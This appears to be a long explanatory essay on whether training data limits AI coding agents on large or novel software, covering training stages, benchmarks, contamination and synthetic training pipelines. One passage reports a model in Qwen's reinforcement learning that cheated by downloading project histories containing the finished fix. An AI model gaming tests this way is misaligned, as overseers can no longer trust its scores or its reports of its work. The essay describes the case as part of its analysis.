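# Does training data limit AI code generation on large and novel software projects?

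## The question and what it takes to understand it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Source code is text, so a model can learn to predict it too. In 2021 a version of OpenAI's Codex model began powering GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types, and writing software has since become one of the main commercial uses of language models. Current models are good at writing short pieces of code, such as a function that sorts a list of dates or a script that renames a folder of photographs.

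A large software project, such as a payment system or a new database, can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and a change in one part can break something far away. Many programmers think models fail on such systems, especially those with an unusual structure, because the models' training text contained nothing like them. Others think the failures are temporary or have little to do with training text. Judging between these views requires knowing how a model learns to program and what "nothing like them" could mean.

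### How a language model comes to write code

Training begins with pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and feed it through the model piece by piece. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns to continue a half-written program without anyone explicitly defining concepts such as loops for it.

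Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made Codex by taking models already trained on general text and training them further on 159 gigabytes of Python. The Python came from 54 million public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. A repository holds a project's files and the history of their changes. Collections have grown since. One of the best documented is The Stack v2, which Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*. They built it from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves source code. They took the latest version of each GitHub project and removed duplicates, machine-generated files and code whose licences restrict reuse, which left code in 619 programming languages. The companies behind the strongest models publish no such inventory, so people who argue about what a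 model was trained on mostly rely on open collections like this one.

Pretraining doesn't check whether the code works, but a later stage, reinforcement learning on tests, does. The model attempts a task that comes with automatic tests, a program runs the tests, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the attempts that passed. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. According to *daVinci-Dev* (2026), between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers usually add an imitation stage in which the model learns from selected records of complete working sessions.

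Reinforcement learning needs more tasks than anyone could write by hand. In its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba describes automatically inserting bugs into working projects that already had tests. The team kept a bug only if it made a test fail and undoing it made the test pass again. This produced about 800,000 tasks. During reinforcement learning, the model's average session grew from 50 steps to 130, which the team took as a sign that it was learning to keep working on longer tasks. Because the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model also learned to cheat by downloading project histories from GitHub that contained the finished fix, and the team had to block the commands it used.

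This stage of training matters to the dispute because the model learns from outcomes as well as examples, so in principle it can find solutions that nobody has published. But the practice tasks come largely from public projects, so they cover much the same range of software as the text the model learned from earlier.

Apart from training, performance also depends on the software around the model, called the harness. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands, reads the results and continues until it stops or someone stops it. The harness gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs its commands. A good harness lets a model look things up and correct itself, so a score always reflects both the model and the harness. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 17 tasks that each call for a complete program. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of them in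 OpenAI's own harness (also named Codex) and 12 in another. Each figure rests on one run per task, so some of that gap may be luck. But the Qwen Team saw something similar in training, where practice in one harness carried over only weakly to others.

### What it means for training data to cover a task

Training data coverage is how much of the code needed for a task, or similar code, was in the text the model learned from. It varies widely between programming languages. The training files of The Stack v2 hold about 192 gigabytes of Python. *How much public Ada source code is there?* (Jones, 2024) put the figure for Ada, a language common in aircraft and railway systems, at 0.6 gigabytes, roughly one three-hundredth as much. Researchers call a language with so little public code a low-resource language. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), four models passed 59–89% of a set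 of hard exercises in widely used languages, 27–84% in low-resource ones, and 0–1% in languages with practically no public code. The first two ranges overlap considerably, so even a small amount of public code seems to help a lot, with pass rates collapsing only when there is almost none.

The number of gigabytes of code a model has trained on is a crude guide to how many kinds of system it has seen, because people copy code constantly. *DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) examined 428 million files on GitHub and found only 85 million distinct ones. Project histories, which model developers increasingly use for training, repeat even more. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) measured 306 public repositories and found that the history of a typical one holds the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code, because each change touches a few lines and leaves the rest of the file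 alone. In a sample of 25 mature projects, the figure was 89. Training on whole histories can therefore multiply the volume of code many times without adding any new kind of system. The extra copies may still teach a model something, such as how programmers revise code, though Chopra makes no claim about their effect on models.

There is a little direct evidence that variety matters separately from the amount of training data. The Qwen Team held that amount fixed and varied only the number of formats in which the model saw its tools described. Scores on a standard set of repair tasks rose with the number of formats. Because the experiment varied tool descriptions and not software, it supports the general idea better than it supports any claim about unusual systems.

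The answer also depends on how much code one asks about. Chopra cites work by Gabel and Su, who found code largely redundant at a scale of one to seven lines. So even for a new program, the training data probably included something very close to any few lines, but may have included nothing like the whole program.

### Three ways for software to be new

Suppose someone wants a model to write a compiler in Ada. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can execute, and textbooks explain its design stage by stage. The model has to express this well-known design in a language that is rare in its training data. This kind of novelty is *unfamiliar parts*, and it also includes using a new library with no public examples.

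Next, a team wants a database that uses the same protocol as PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database, so that existing programs can connect to it unchanged. But this database would store its data on customers' phones. Public code has many examples of the protocol, and there is plenty of material about storing data on phones. The difficulty is in combining the two. A program that uses this protocol relies on being able to read back what it has just written, but a phone may be offline. Material about either part alone doesn't explain what should happen then. We call this an *unfamiliar combination*.

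The last kind is a product nobody has specified. For example, a hospital wants software to plan its operating rooms in a way no present product does, and the surgeons, nurses and managers have not agreed on what a good plan is. The language may be Python and every part ordinary, but the project lacks a reference program, an existing program whose behavior the new code must match. With *no reference*, testers have nothing to derive tests from, and when an agent says it has finished, nobody can quickly tell whether it is right.

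Real projects mix these, and the mixture matters more than how unusual any one element is. The Ada compiler is poorly covered by training data but easy to check, because a tester can give the same program to it and to an established compiler and compare the results.

### From single functions to whole programs

Researchers have kept enlarging the unit of code they ask models to write, because each one has stopped being a useful test. In 2021 the unit was a single function. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, each with a short description and about eight tests. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing exercises, and a model that repeats an answer it has seen gives little evidence of its ability. Having a test's answer or the original code in the training data is called contamination, and it has been a problem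 for the field ever since.

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3, the general model that preceded it, solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex found at least one working solution for 70.2%. These scores are called pass@1 and pass@100. If a model produces *n* solutions and *c* of them pass, Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* solutions drawn at random from the *n* passes, as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. They also noticed that Codex had trouble with descriptions that chained many operations together, even within one function.

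Three years later, leading models solved more than 90% of the problems in HumanEval. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on writing 980 functions taken out of real projects, many of which depended on code elsewhere in the project. No model got more than 30% right.

By then, researchers had begun testing models on repairs to existing projects. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 popular Python projects, together with the fixes that the maintainers had accepted. The average fix touches 33 lines in a project of 438,000. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model in the original test, solved 1.96% of the problems. Models then had almost no harness. Claude 2 received the problem report and some files picked by a keyword search, and had to write the fix in one attempt, without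 opening another file or running a test. With one common setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half the cases. The search was only part of the problem, since Claude 2 solved just 4.8% even when given exactly the right files.

Models now score at or near the maximum on both kinds of task. On *SvelteBench Visualization*, a leaderboard for short web-page components, 31 models, including GPT-6 Astra, had scores of 100% in October 2026. Repairs are usually measured with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024 after engineers had removed unfair ones. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% on this benchmark and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 96.0%.

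Those last two figures need care. OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark in February, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. Reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks they audited had flaws that made them extremely hard or impossible to pass, and every model OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes from memory. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500. A model that scores 96.2% fails only 19 tasks, so it must pass at least 63 of the flawed ones. It may be guessing unstated requirements well, or remembering them. Either way, scores near the top of the benchmark no longer distinguish between strong models.

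Since 2025, researchers have moved on to testing agents on whole programs. In *Zero2Repo*, an agent starts with a product description and an empty folder, and hidden tests determine its score. Yang and colleagues still derive every task from an existing open-source project.

### Three answers, and why a buyer should care

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a September test of eight models on ten tasks in private code licensed from working businesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 96.2% on repairs to public code, succeeded in 16.2% of its attempts. The best result was 38.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Ten tasks from one small company are too few to establish exact figures, but a gap of eighty points needs explaining, and the dispute is over three proposed explanations.

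One answer is that training data sets the limit, so models do well on tasks that public code covers and badly on tasks it doesn't, such as work in a private codebase. Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, reasons this way about a 100,000-line compiler that a model wrote. The compiler handles correct programs well but is very poor at spotting faulty ones, which Jones attributes to the scarcity of faulty programs in public code.

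Another view is that larger models, more training on tests and better harnesses remove the limit. Its supporters can point to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 33.8% on the same private tasks in the same harness, twice the score of GPT-5.6 Sol. They can also point to the steady growth of models' time horizon, the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time.

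The third answer is that the limit lies in specifying what the software must do and checking whether it does. One of the private tasks is to repair a billing system in which every business settles its tax differently. The request is one paragraph long, and the agent must work out the rest from the code and the connected services, which a skilled newcomer to the company would also struggle to do.

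People who choose tools tend to settle the question by looking at a leaderboard. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies buy tools based on the same scores that laboratories use to promote their models. These scores become less useful over time. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark and estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

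What a manager should delegate to AI depends on which answer is right. If training data sets the limit, it depends on how ordinary the project is, so the manager can delegate web forms and keep an unusual scheduling engine for people. If scale and tools remove the limit, a task that failed in the spring is worth retrying in the autumn, and it makes little sense to reorganize a team around this year's weaknesses. If the trouble lies in specification and checking, the company should spend its money on written requirements and tests, whichever model it uses. In that case, a company replacing an old payroll system, which can check the new one against ten years of payslips, would be in a far better position than one inventing a product, even if the payroll rules are odder than anything on GitHub.

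## The case that training data sets the limit

The argument that training data sets the limit starts from the fact that small pieces of code repeat across projects but whole systems do not. A model that learns by predicting text should therefore write the pieces well and put together an unusual system badly. Researchers measured the repetition years before any language model could program, but whether the conclusion about models follows is harder to settle.

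### Small pieces repeat, whole systems do not

*A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (Gabel and Su, 2010) begins with a thought experiment. A programmer with a broken keyboard can only copy and paste, but may copy from all the code anyone has ever written. How much of a new project can the programmer finish?

Gabel and Su measured redundancy in 6,000 open-source projects written in C, C++ and Java, 420 million lines in all, which they used as a stand-in for all existing code. For each project, they took runs of a fixed number of consecutive tokens and searched the rest of the collection for matches. A token counts as redundant if at least one run containing it appears elsewhere, and a project's score is the share of its tokens that are redundant. Because programmers choose variable names freely, Gabel and Su also counted matches after replacing names with placeholders, so that "total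 = total + x" matches "sum = sum + y". They ignored duplicate files, files that shared a name and the standard lines at the top of a file, because they wanted to find code that people had written independently. The table gives the median project's score with names replaced by placeholders.

| Length of run | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (about 1 line) | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| 20 tokens (about 3 lines) | 59.5% | 48.1% | 72.2% |
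| 35 tokens (about 6 lines) | 14.8% | 9.8% | 23.0% |
| 77 tokens (about 13 lines) | 4.5% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 120 tokens (about 20 lines) | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.6% |

Almost every individual line already exists somewhere, but almost no 13-line passage does. Allowing up to four tokens in a run to differ raises the table's scores at 20 tokens to 97–99%, but those at 77 tokens stay at 7% or below.

A larger collection might not have helped much. Gabel and Su repeated the 20-token count for one project, a strategy game, against increasingly large samples of the collection, and the score was rising only slowly before they had used half of it. This result covers only one project at one length, but it fits the supporters' case because it suggests that more code of the same kind adds few new pieces. Specialized software also seemed to repeat less. Hugin, a program that stitches photographs into panoramas,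 scored exceptionally low even for short runs, which Gabel and Su suspected was because of its subject. They expected automation to reach the most menial and repetitive tasks, but wrote that "full automation of system-level development tasks is likely to remain elusive".

The changes programmers make to existing code follow the same pattern. *The Remarkable Role of Similarity in Redundancy-based Program Repair* (2018) cites a count in 12 Apache Foundation projects, where 43% of changes were redundant at the level of single lines. In another count of six projects, only 3–17% of whole commits (saved sets of changes) were redundant in that way.

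All these counts compare text, which is a poor guide to design. Two online shops may share no 13-line passage and still have the same architecture, down to the order in which they charge the card and reserve the stock. Public code therefore covers designs much better than the table suggests. By the table's measure, even a 20-line program is almost entirely new, yet current models write such programs all the time. New text can't be what stops them, so if training data sets the limit, the limit must lie in how larger parts are arranged.

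### What a predictor learns from repetition

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, a group that included both Gabel and Su, asked whether a statistical model could make use of the repetition. They reasoned that programming languages allow endless complexity, but "the programs that real people actually write are mostly simple and rather repetitive". They used an n-gram model, a much simpler ancestor of today's language models, which guesses the next token by counting what came after the same few tokens in its training text. With three tokens of context, the estimate is

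p(a₄ | a₁a₂a₃) = count(a₁a₂a₃a₄) / count(a₁a₂a₃ followed by anything).

They measured the model's uncertainty with cross-entropy, the average surprise per token over a text of *n* tokens:

H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | the tokens before aᵢ).

A score of H bits means the model is, on average, about as unsure as someone choosing among 2^H equally likely tokens. English scored a little under 8 bits, or nearly 256 choices. Ten Java projects typically scored between 3 and 4 bits, or 8 to 16 choices, and sometimes below 2 bits. Hindle and colleagues found that adding the model's guesses to the two suggestions displayed by a popular code editor would have saved programmers 61% more keystrokes than the editor's suggestions alone. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, 2018) found that code is more repetitive than English in many programming languages, partly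 because of grammar and partly because people choose to write code repetitively.

The n-gram model learned very local patterns. Its predictions stopped improving once it could see the previous two or three tokens. A model trained on one project always predicted that project better than the other nine, so it also learned the habits of particular projects. This fits a tool that can complete lines but can't design systems. But the locality is partly a limit of n-gram models, which can't use distant context even when it matters. A modern language model can read many whole files before it writes a line, including files from the project it is working on.

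The clearest evidence that large neural models also depend on how often they have seen something concerns facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took questions such as where the poet Dante was born and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. To check that the documents were the cause, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had previously had many documents. The questions with few documents were not harder in themselves,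 since people given the background text did best on those.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times more than BLOOM, to do well on rare questions. Mixing in new sources of text would add little, because the large collections mostly cover the same facts. Letting the model look up a relevant document worked much better. *CoLoTa* (2025) mentions a related result for programming, in which models with advanced coding skills did considerably worse on tasks with rare labels than on those with common ones.

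However, nobody can work out a fact like Dante's birthplace by reasoning, whereas a programmer who knows the rules of a language can work out a program they have never seen. The results of Kandpal and colleagues therefore apply well to unfamiliar parts, such as the exact name of a function in a little-used library, but less well to unfamiliar combinations of parts the model knows.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues came closer to testing skill by changing one rule in each of 11 tasks that models did well. They told models about ThonPy, a made-up language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, then asked them to write programs in it and work out what given programs would do. Other tasks included adding numbers in base 9 and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They also asked simple control questions, such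 as which number comes next in base 9, to check whether a model had understood the new rule.

GPT-4 usually answered the control questions correctly, but it and the three other models in the study did consistently worse on the altered tasks. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When asked to write a program that draws an object, GPT-3.5 produced a valid program 99% of the time, but only 62% of the time when the object had to be upside down. The models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer in text. Wu and colleagues cite another group's finding that larger models can do worse when a task contradicts their training text, because they rely on that text more.

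Even so, the models usually scored above chance on the altered tasks, and those that did better on the ordinary version mostly did better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist in the same model. Some altered tasks may also be harder for anyone, as they acknowledge for base 11.

The models in both studies are long out of date, and they lacked tools that coding agents now have. In their main tests, Kandpal and colleagues gave the model nothing to consult, and GPT-4 had to write ThonPy without running it. An agent can search the documentation, run its program and notice that every item is off by one. Models still tend to fall back on the common version of a task, which matters most when nothing in the environment reveals the mistake.

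### The argument as people make it now

Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) make the fullest recent case for this in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*. They point out that much business software is in private codebases, which differ from the open-source code that dominates training. A company's internal library may define functions that appear only a few times anywhere, so a model has few examples to learn from and often invents functions that sound right. They give an example in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, where the model correctly picked a theorem of Dirichlet's about prime numbers but made up a sensible name for it. The real name was rare in public code. They also cite results from HumanEval, the 2021 set of short exercises, where the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Coder solved 83% in Python and 27% in D, a language with much less public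 code.

New programming tools and styles start with no code for a model to learn from, even if they later become popular. This was true of the new way of writing components that the web library React introduced in 2019. Gu and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3-mini for a proof in Lean 4, and it wrote one in Lean 3 syntax. They attributed this to the larger amount of Lean 3 code in its training data.

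Their argument also applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by writing code that passes tests. The hardest kinds of programming, such as writing fast compilers or large programs that do many things at once, are rare in public code because few people can do them. They also give little feedback, since a programmer often can't tell whether such a design works until all of it is in place. A model needs partial successes to learn from, and it gets few on programs like these. This is probably the best reply to the suggestion that reinforcement learning lets a model get past the limits of its training text.

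In a mid-2025 interview with Brodsky for *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*, Alex Gu said that working with rare languages and libraries means extrapolating, which is "often harder than reiterating code similar to the training distribution". Brodsky writes that agents are less effective on legacy systems, scientific computing and internal tools.

Gu and colleagues do not treat these problems as permanent, though. They propose remedies, including further training on a particular codebase and better lookup of documentation. One of their examples was already out of date when they published it. Google's Gemma 3 wrote invalid code in Triton, a specialized language for graphics chips, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 did not make the same mistake.

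*When Do LLMs Fail at Programming?*, a May 2025 post on the blog AkitaOnRails, blames training data for a failed attempt to build a small chat program with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Zig, a young language whose syntax still changes. The model kept writing outdated Zig and got past the errors only when the author gave it pages of the official documentation. It wrote a build script flawlessly, which the author assumed was because the training data held many such scripts. After four or five hours and more than $50, the chat program still couldn't display a reply. The author argues that most serious codebases, such as Amazon's shop, are closed and that public code is mostly basic and bad. This is one attempt by someone who did not know Zig, so it can't show where the limit lies, but the model's better performance on the build script is what we would expect if training data sets the limit.

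The best-known complaint came from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In October 2025 he released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage of building a small ChatGPT-like chatbot. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy said that coding agents had been "net unhelpful" in writing it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents were very good at code that occurs often on the internet, but nanochat was not that kind of code, and agents were "not very good at code that has never been written before." For example, nanochat trains a model on eight graphics chips, which must keep combining their results. Most people use a ready-made component called DDP for this. Karpathy had written a custom replacement, and the models kept trying to replace it with DDP. They also added unnecessary error handling and used outdated functions.

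In the same project, the models did help Karpathy rewrite one component in Rust, a language he knew less well. Public Rust code is plentiful, and Karpathy had tests and a Python version to check the result against. The trouble with DDP came instead from an unfamiliar combination. The models knew DDP and could presumably have written a replacement if asked, but they failed to recognize that this project worked without it. Training on thousands of examples of the usual arrangement seems to have hurt them, much as the habit of counting from 0 hurt models writing ThonPy.

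Karpathy changed his mind within months. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, from early 2026, reports his view that agents had barely worked before December 2025 but had since become reliable, because the models were better and could stay on a task for longer. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*, reports that by March Karpathy had almost entirely stopped typing code. His example in The Decoder was a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes. A dashboard is ordinary software, so the example shows that agents had improved, but not that they could handle a project like nanochat. Since he writes almost none of his code by hand, he presumably delegates some unusual code too.

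Others still make the argument in 2026, as Jones does about the AI-written C compiler.

### Twenty components out of a thousand

Does it follow that a model must fail on a system unlike any in its training data? A small calculation shows that something is missing. Suppose that all software consisted of 1,000 well-known components, such as a login page, a payment form or a queue of background jobs, and that a system was a choice of 20 of them. The number of possible systems would be

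C(1000, 20) = 1000! / (20! × 980!) ≈ 3 × 10⁴¹.

If programmers had published a billion projects, each with a different choice of components, those projects would cover about one in every 3 × 10³² possible systems. Most choices would make no sense, but if only one in a billion billion did, about 3 × 10²³ sensible systems would remain. The calculation also leaves out the many ways of connecting the same 20 components.

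No collection of code can cover whole systems, even one a thousand times larger than today's. But human programmers are in the same position. An experienced one may have worked on a few dozen systems and can still build one that nobody has built before, as the people who wrote the first database did.

The argument must therefore also assume that models do not learn to combine parts, or learn to do so only for combinations close to those in their training text. Without this assumption, the measurements show only that large systems are new, which is undisputed.

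Training data may set the limit because published code mostly shows finished work, while the skill lies in producing it. Karpathy told Patel that programmers grow a project in chunks rather than writing it from top to bottom, and that the finished files contain no record of this. Gu and colleagues note that raw GitHub text leaves out much of the development process, such as failed builds and the edits that fixed them, which companies like Google record internally. Patel also asked why models struggled to add published techniques to nanochat when the papers, and perhaps the code, were public. Karpathy answered, "They know, but they don't fully know," meaning that they had the knowledge but could not fit it to the assumptions of that project.

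There are also reasons to doubt this argument. Every project in the training data is an example of combining parts, and a model could learn the general skill from many examples, as people do. Developers now train models on project histories and working sessions, which show some of the missing process, and reinforcement learning can reach combinations that nobody has published. Gu and colleagues describe AlphaDev, a system that used reinforcement learning in 2023 to find record-setting code for sorting lists of three to five items, although a programmer soon wrote something shorter and faster by hand. The correlation that Wu and colleagues found suggests that improvement on ordinary tasks carries over at least partly to altered ones.

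The premise is also separate from the worry that small errors accumulate over a long task, which would affect familiar software as well.

### What the view predicts

That models do better on what they have seen more of is well supported, and it would hold even if they combined parts perfectly well. For training data to set a limit, the effect has to persist as models improve, and it has to show in the arrangement of parts as well as in the parts themselves. This leads to predictions that evidence can contradict:

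- Scores should follow the amount of public code in a language or library, and the gaps should stay wide in newer models. Languages that almost nobody uses are the hardest test.
- Documentation should fix a missing fact, such as the name of a function, and should do much less for an unusual arrangement of known parts.
- Agents that build whole programs should do well when the original is public. They should do much worse when its behavior has been changed, or when its authors wrote it after the model's training data ended.
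- When there is no finished program to copy, agents should drift towards the common design even after the user has asked for something else, as the models did with DDP.
- Larger models and more training on tests should raise scores on ordinary software faster than on unusual software.
- Each feature that a project gains takes it further from anything in the training data, so the quality of an agent's changes should fall as the project grows, and fall faster when the project was unusual to begin with.

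## The case that scale and tools close the gap

People who expect models to get past these failures can accept every measurement of how often code repeats. They dispute the inference that a model can't build a system if it has seen nothing like it. In their view, a model can make up for missing training data by running and repairing its code, practising on tasks that developers create, and working with better plans and notes. They add that each new generation of models can handle longer tasks.

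### Testing instead of remembering

Suppose an agent must use a company's internal library that appears nowhere in public code. It guesses a function's name incorrectly, and the compiler reports that no such function exists. The agent then searches the library's files, finds the real name and tries again. The model received the error message and the files while working, so neither had to be in its training data. Training only had to teach it to make a plausible first guess and to read errors. If a programming language is unfamiliar, the agent can use one it knows to write a program that generates the code it needs, a technique called metaprogramming.

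Repeated attempts also make success much more likely. An agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95% chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts. This is why Codex solved many more HumanEval problems in 2021 with 100 attempts per problem than with one. But something still has to identify a successful attempt, and in that experiment the benchmark's own tests did so.

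Long tasks raise a different worry, which is that small errors pile up. If each of *n* steps goes wrong with probability *e*, and any error left standing ruins the result, the chance of success is (1 − e)ⁿ. For 300 steps at 99% reliability, this gives

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Now suppose the agent tests its work as it goes, and its checks catch and fix a share *c* of the errors. The chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. If the checks deal with nine errors in ten, this gives

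0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

A model with one-tenth the error rate would do equally well without any checks. By the same formula, the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of roughly ln 2 / (e(1 − c)) steps, which is 69 steps without checks and 693 with them.

The formula treats errors as independent, but they often aren't. An agent that misreads a requirement will write the wrong code and then a test that expects the wrong result, so the test passes. If this happens on one project in five, the 74% falls to about 59%, and even perfect checks can't raise it above 80%.

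Errors also cluster, so the 5% figure is too low. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half its tasks and goes wrong on 2% of the steps in the other half. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, but it completes about half of its 300-step tasks. But supporters of the training-data view would expect the errors to cluster in unusual projects. If the error rate there were 3% per step and checks caught only half the errors, the chance of completing 300 steps would be about 1%.

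Direct evidence points to a smaller benefit from checks than the arithmetic does. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than the others. This is a correlation, and the effect may be small because a model's misunderstandings carry over into the checks it writes.

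### Manufacturing practice

Gu and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning works poorly for the hardest kinds of programming because a model rarely succeeds at them and so has little to learn from. One response is to generate many practice tasks of suitable difficulty, each with an automatic reward.

SWE-smith, a 2025 pipeline, breaks working projects and has the agent repair them, much as the Qwen Team did. These tasks can only involve behavior that already has tests.

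Ye and colleagues, most of them at Xiaomi, removed that restriction with CodeMidas, which needs only source code. An agent searches a public project for a feature that users can reach from outside, such as a command. It deletes the code behind the feature, tidies what remains into a sensible starting point, and describes what the feature must do. An agent then runs the original code on many inputs and turns the results into hidden tests. Another pass removes any test that requires something the description doesn't mention, such as the exact wording of an error message. Finally, the pipeline runs the tests in six fresh copies of the project, where they must fail in the two without the feature and pass in the four with the original code.

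In another filter, an agent tries to cheat by searching for leftovers of the deleted code. A strong model also attempts each task several times, and the pipeline keeps only the tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. That suits the training method, GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If 8 of 32 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, and training moves the model towards the successes. If all 32 pass or all 32 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

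This produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 languages, with a median solution of 142 lines. Ye and colleagues used them to train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, and its scores rose on all five outside benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a set of repair tasks. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild complete command-line programs, the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. Filtering the tasks mattered more than the number of tasks. The model scored 17.1% on DeepSWE after training on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks and 17.6% after training on 1,000 filtered ones.

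*From Repositories to Training Environments*, from November 2026, works with whole projects. Its pipeline, RepoFactory, takes a Python project that has tests, writes a specification of it, and asks an agent to rebuild everything from that specification. A construction agent then improves each task over up to 12 rounds, which the paper calls the Environment Evolution Loop, by trying to raise a score

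Q = A × C × S.

*A* is 1 if the original project passes all the tests and the untouched workspace gets nothing, and 0 otherwise. *C* measures how entangled the project is. It equals R / N², where *N* is the number of functions and *R* counts the pairs in which one function can reach the other through a chain of calls, including each function paired with itself. A hundred functions that never call each other score 100 / 10,000 = 0.01, and a hundred that can all reach one another score 1. *S* measures size:

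S = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of outside libraries) − 2.

The agent may change the project, its description and its tests together, and it keeps a revision aimed at *C* or *S* only if that score goes up. Computing the scores takes little compute because no model has to attempt the task. The agent also learns from the validity check what to repair. In a trial on 500 projects, repairs raised the number of usable tasks from 169 to 347.

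The final training used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max attempted the tasks, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B learned from the better attempts. The small model's score on NL2Repo-Bench, which tests whether a model can build a complete Python library from a written description, rose from 23.8% to 46.4%. Without the loop it reached 41.3%, so most of the gain came from practice on whole projects and about five points from the loop. The same procedure with SWE-smith's repair tasks left the small model slightly worse than before on all five benchmarks. This result is weak evidence about SWE-smith in reinforcement learning, but it suggests that practice on repairs does not teach a model to build whole projects.

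Some of the evidence from manufactured tasks seems to support the view that training data sets the limit. The small model scored 36.5% after 3,000 tasks and 46.4% after 5,577, with no sign of levelling off, so wider coverage kept helping. Its gains were also largest on the kind of work it had practised. It gained 22.6 points on building Python libraries but only 1.3 on repairs in other languages.

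On the other hand, the projects behind these tasks were already public, and pretraining had probably included many of them. The tasks added practice, and MiMo-V2.5 got much better at building whole programs after practising on pieces of about 142 lines. Exposure to more similar programs doesn't easily explain that improvement. Late in training, the model also made 84 reading and searching requests before its first edit on ProgramBench, up from 56 early on, and finished in fewer turns.

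The training-data view therefore still holds in a weaker form. What a model has practised matters as well as what it has read, and developers can give it more practice, though not yet of every kind. RepoFactory and CodeMidas both take their expected results from a program that already works, so neither can produce a project with nothing to check against. RepoFactory also leaves out projects that need outside services, graphical interfaces or special hardware, and any with 40,000 or more lines of Python. CodeMidas discards every task that its strong model always failed, and those tasks would tend to include the most unusual work.

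### Plans, summaries and sub-agents

A model can also fail at a large project because it loses track of its own plan. Coding agents usually plan in prose, often in a text file that they revise as they go. Over a long project, two parts of the plan may overlap, or a module may expect data that no other module produces.

*RPG* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) replaces the prose with a graph called a Repository Planning Graph. Its system, ZeroRepo, first has the model choose the program's features with help from a catalogue of 1.5 million software features. The model groups the features into modules, assigns each module a folder and files, and records what data passes between modules. It then decides which functions each file must contain. It writes code only after this planning, starting with the parts that others depend on. For each function, it writes a test first and then has up to eight rounds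 to make the function pass.

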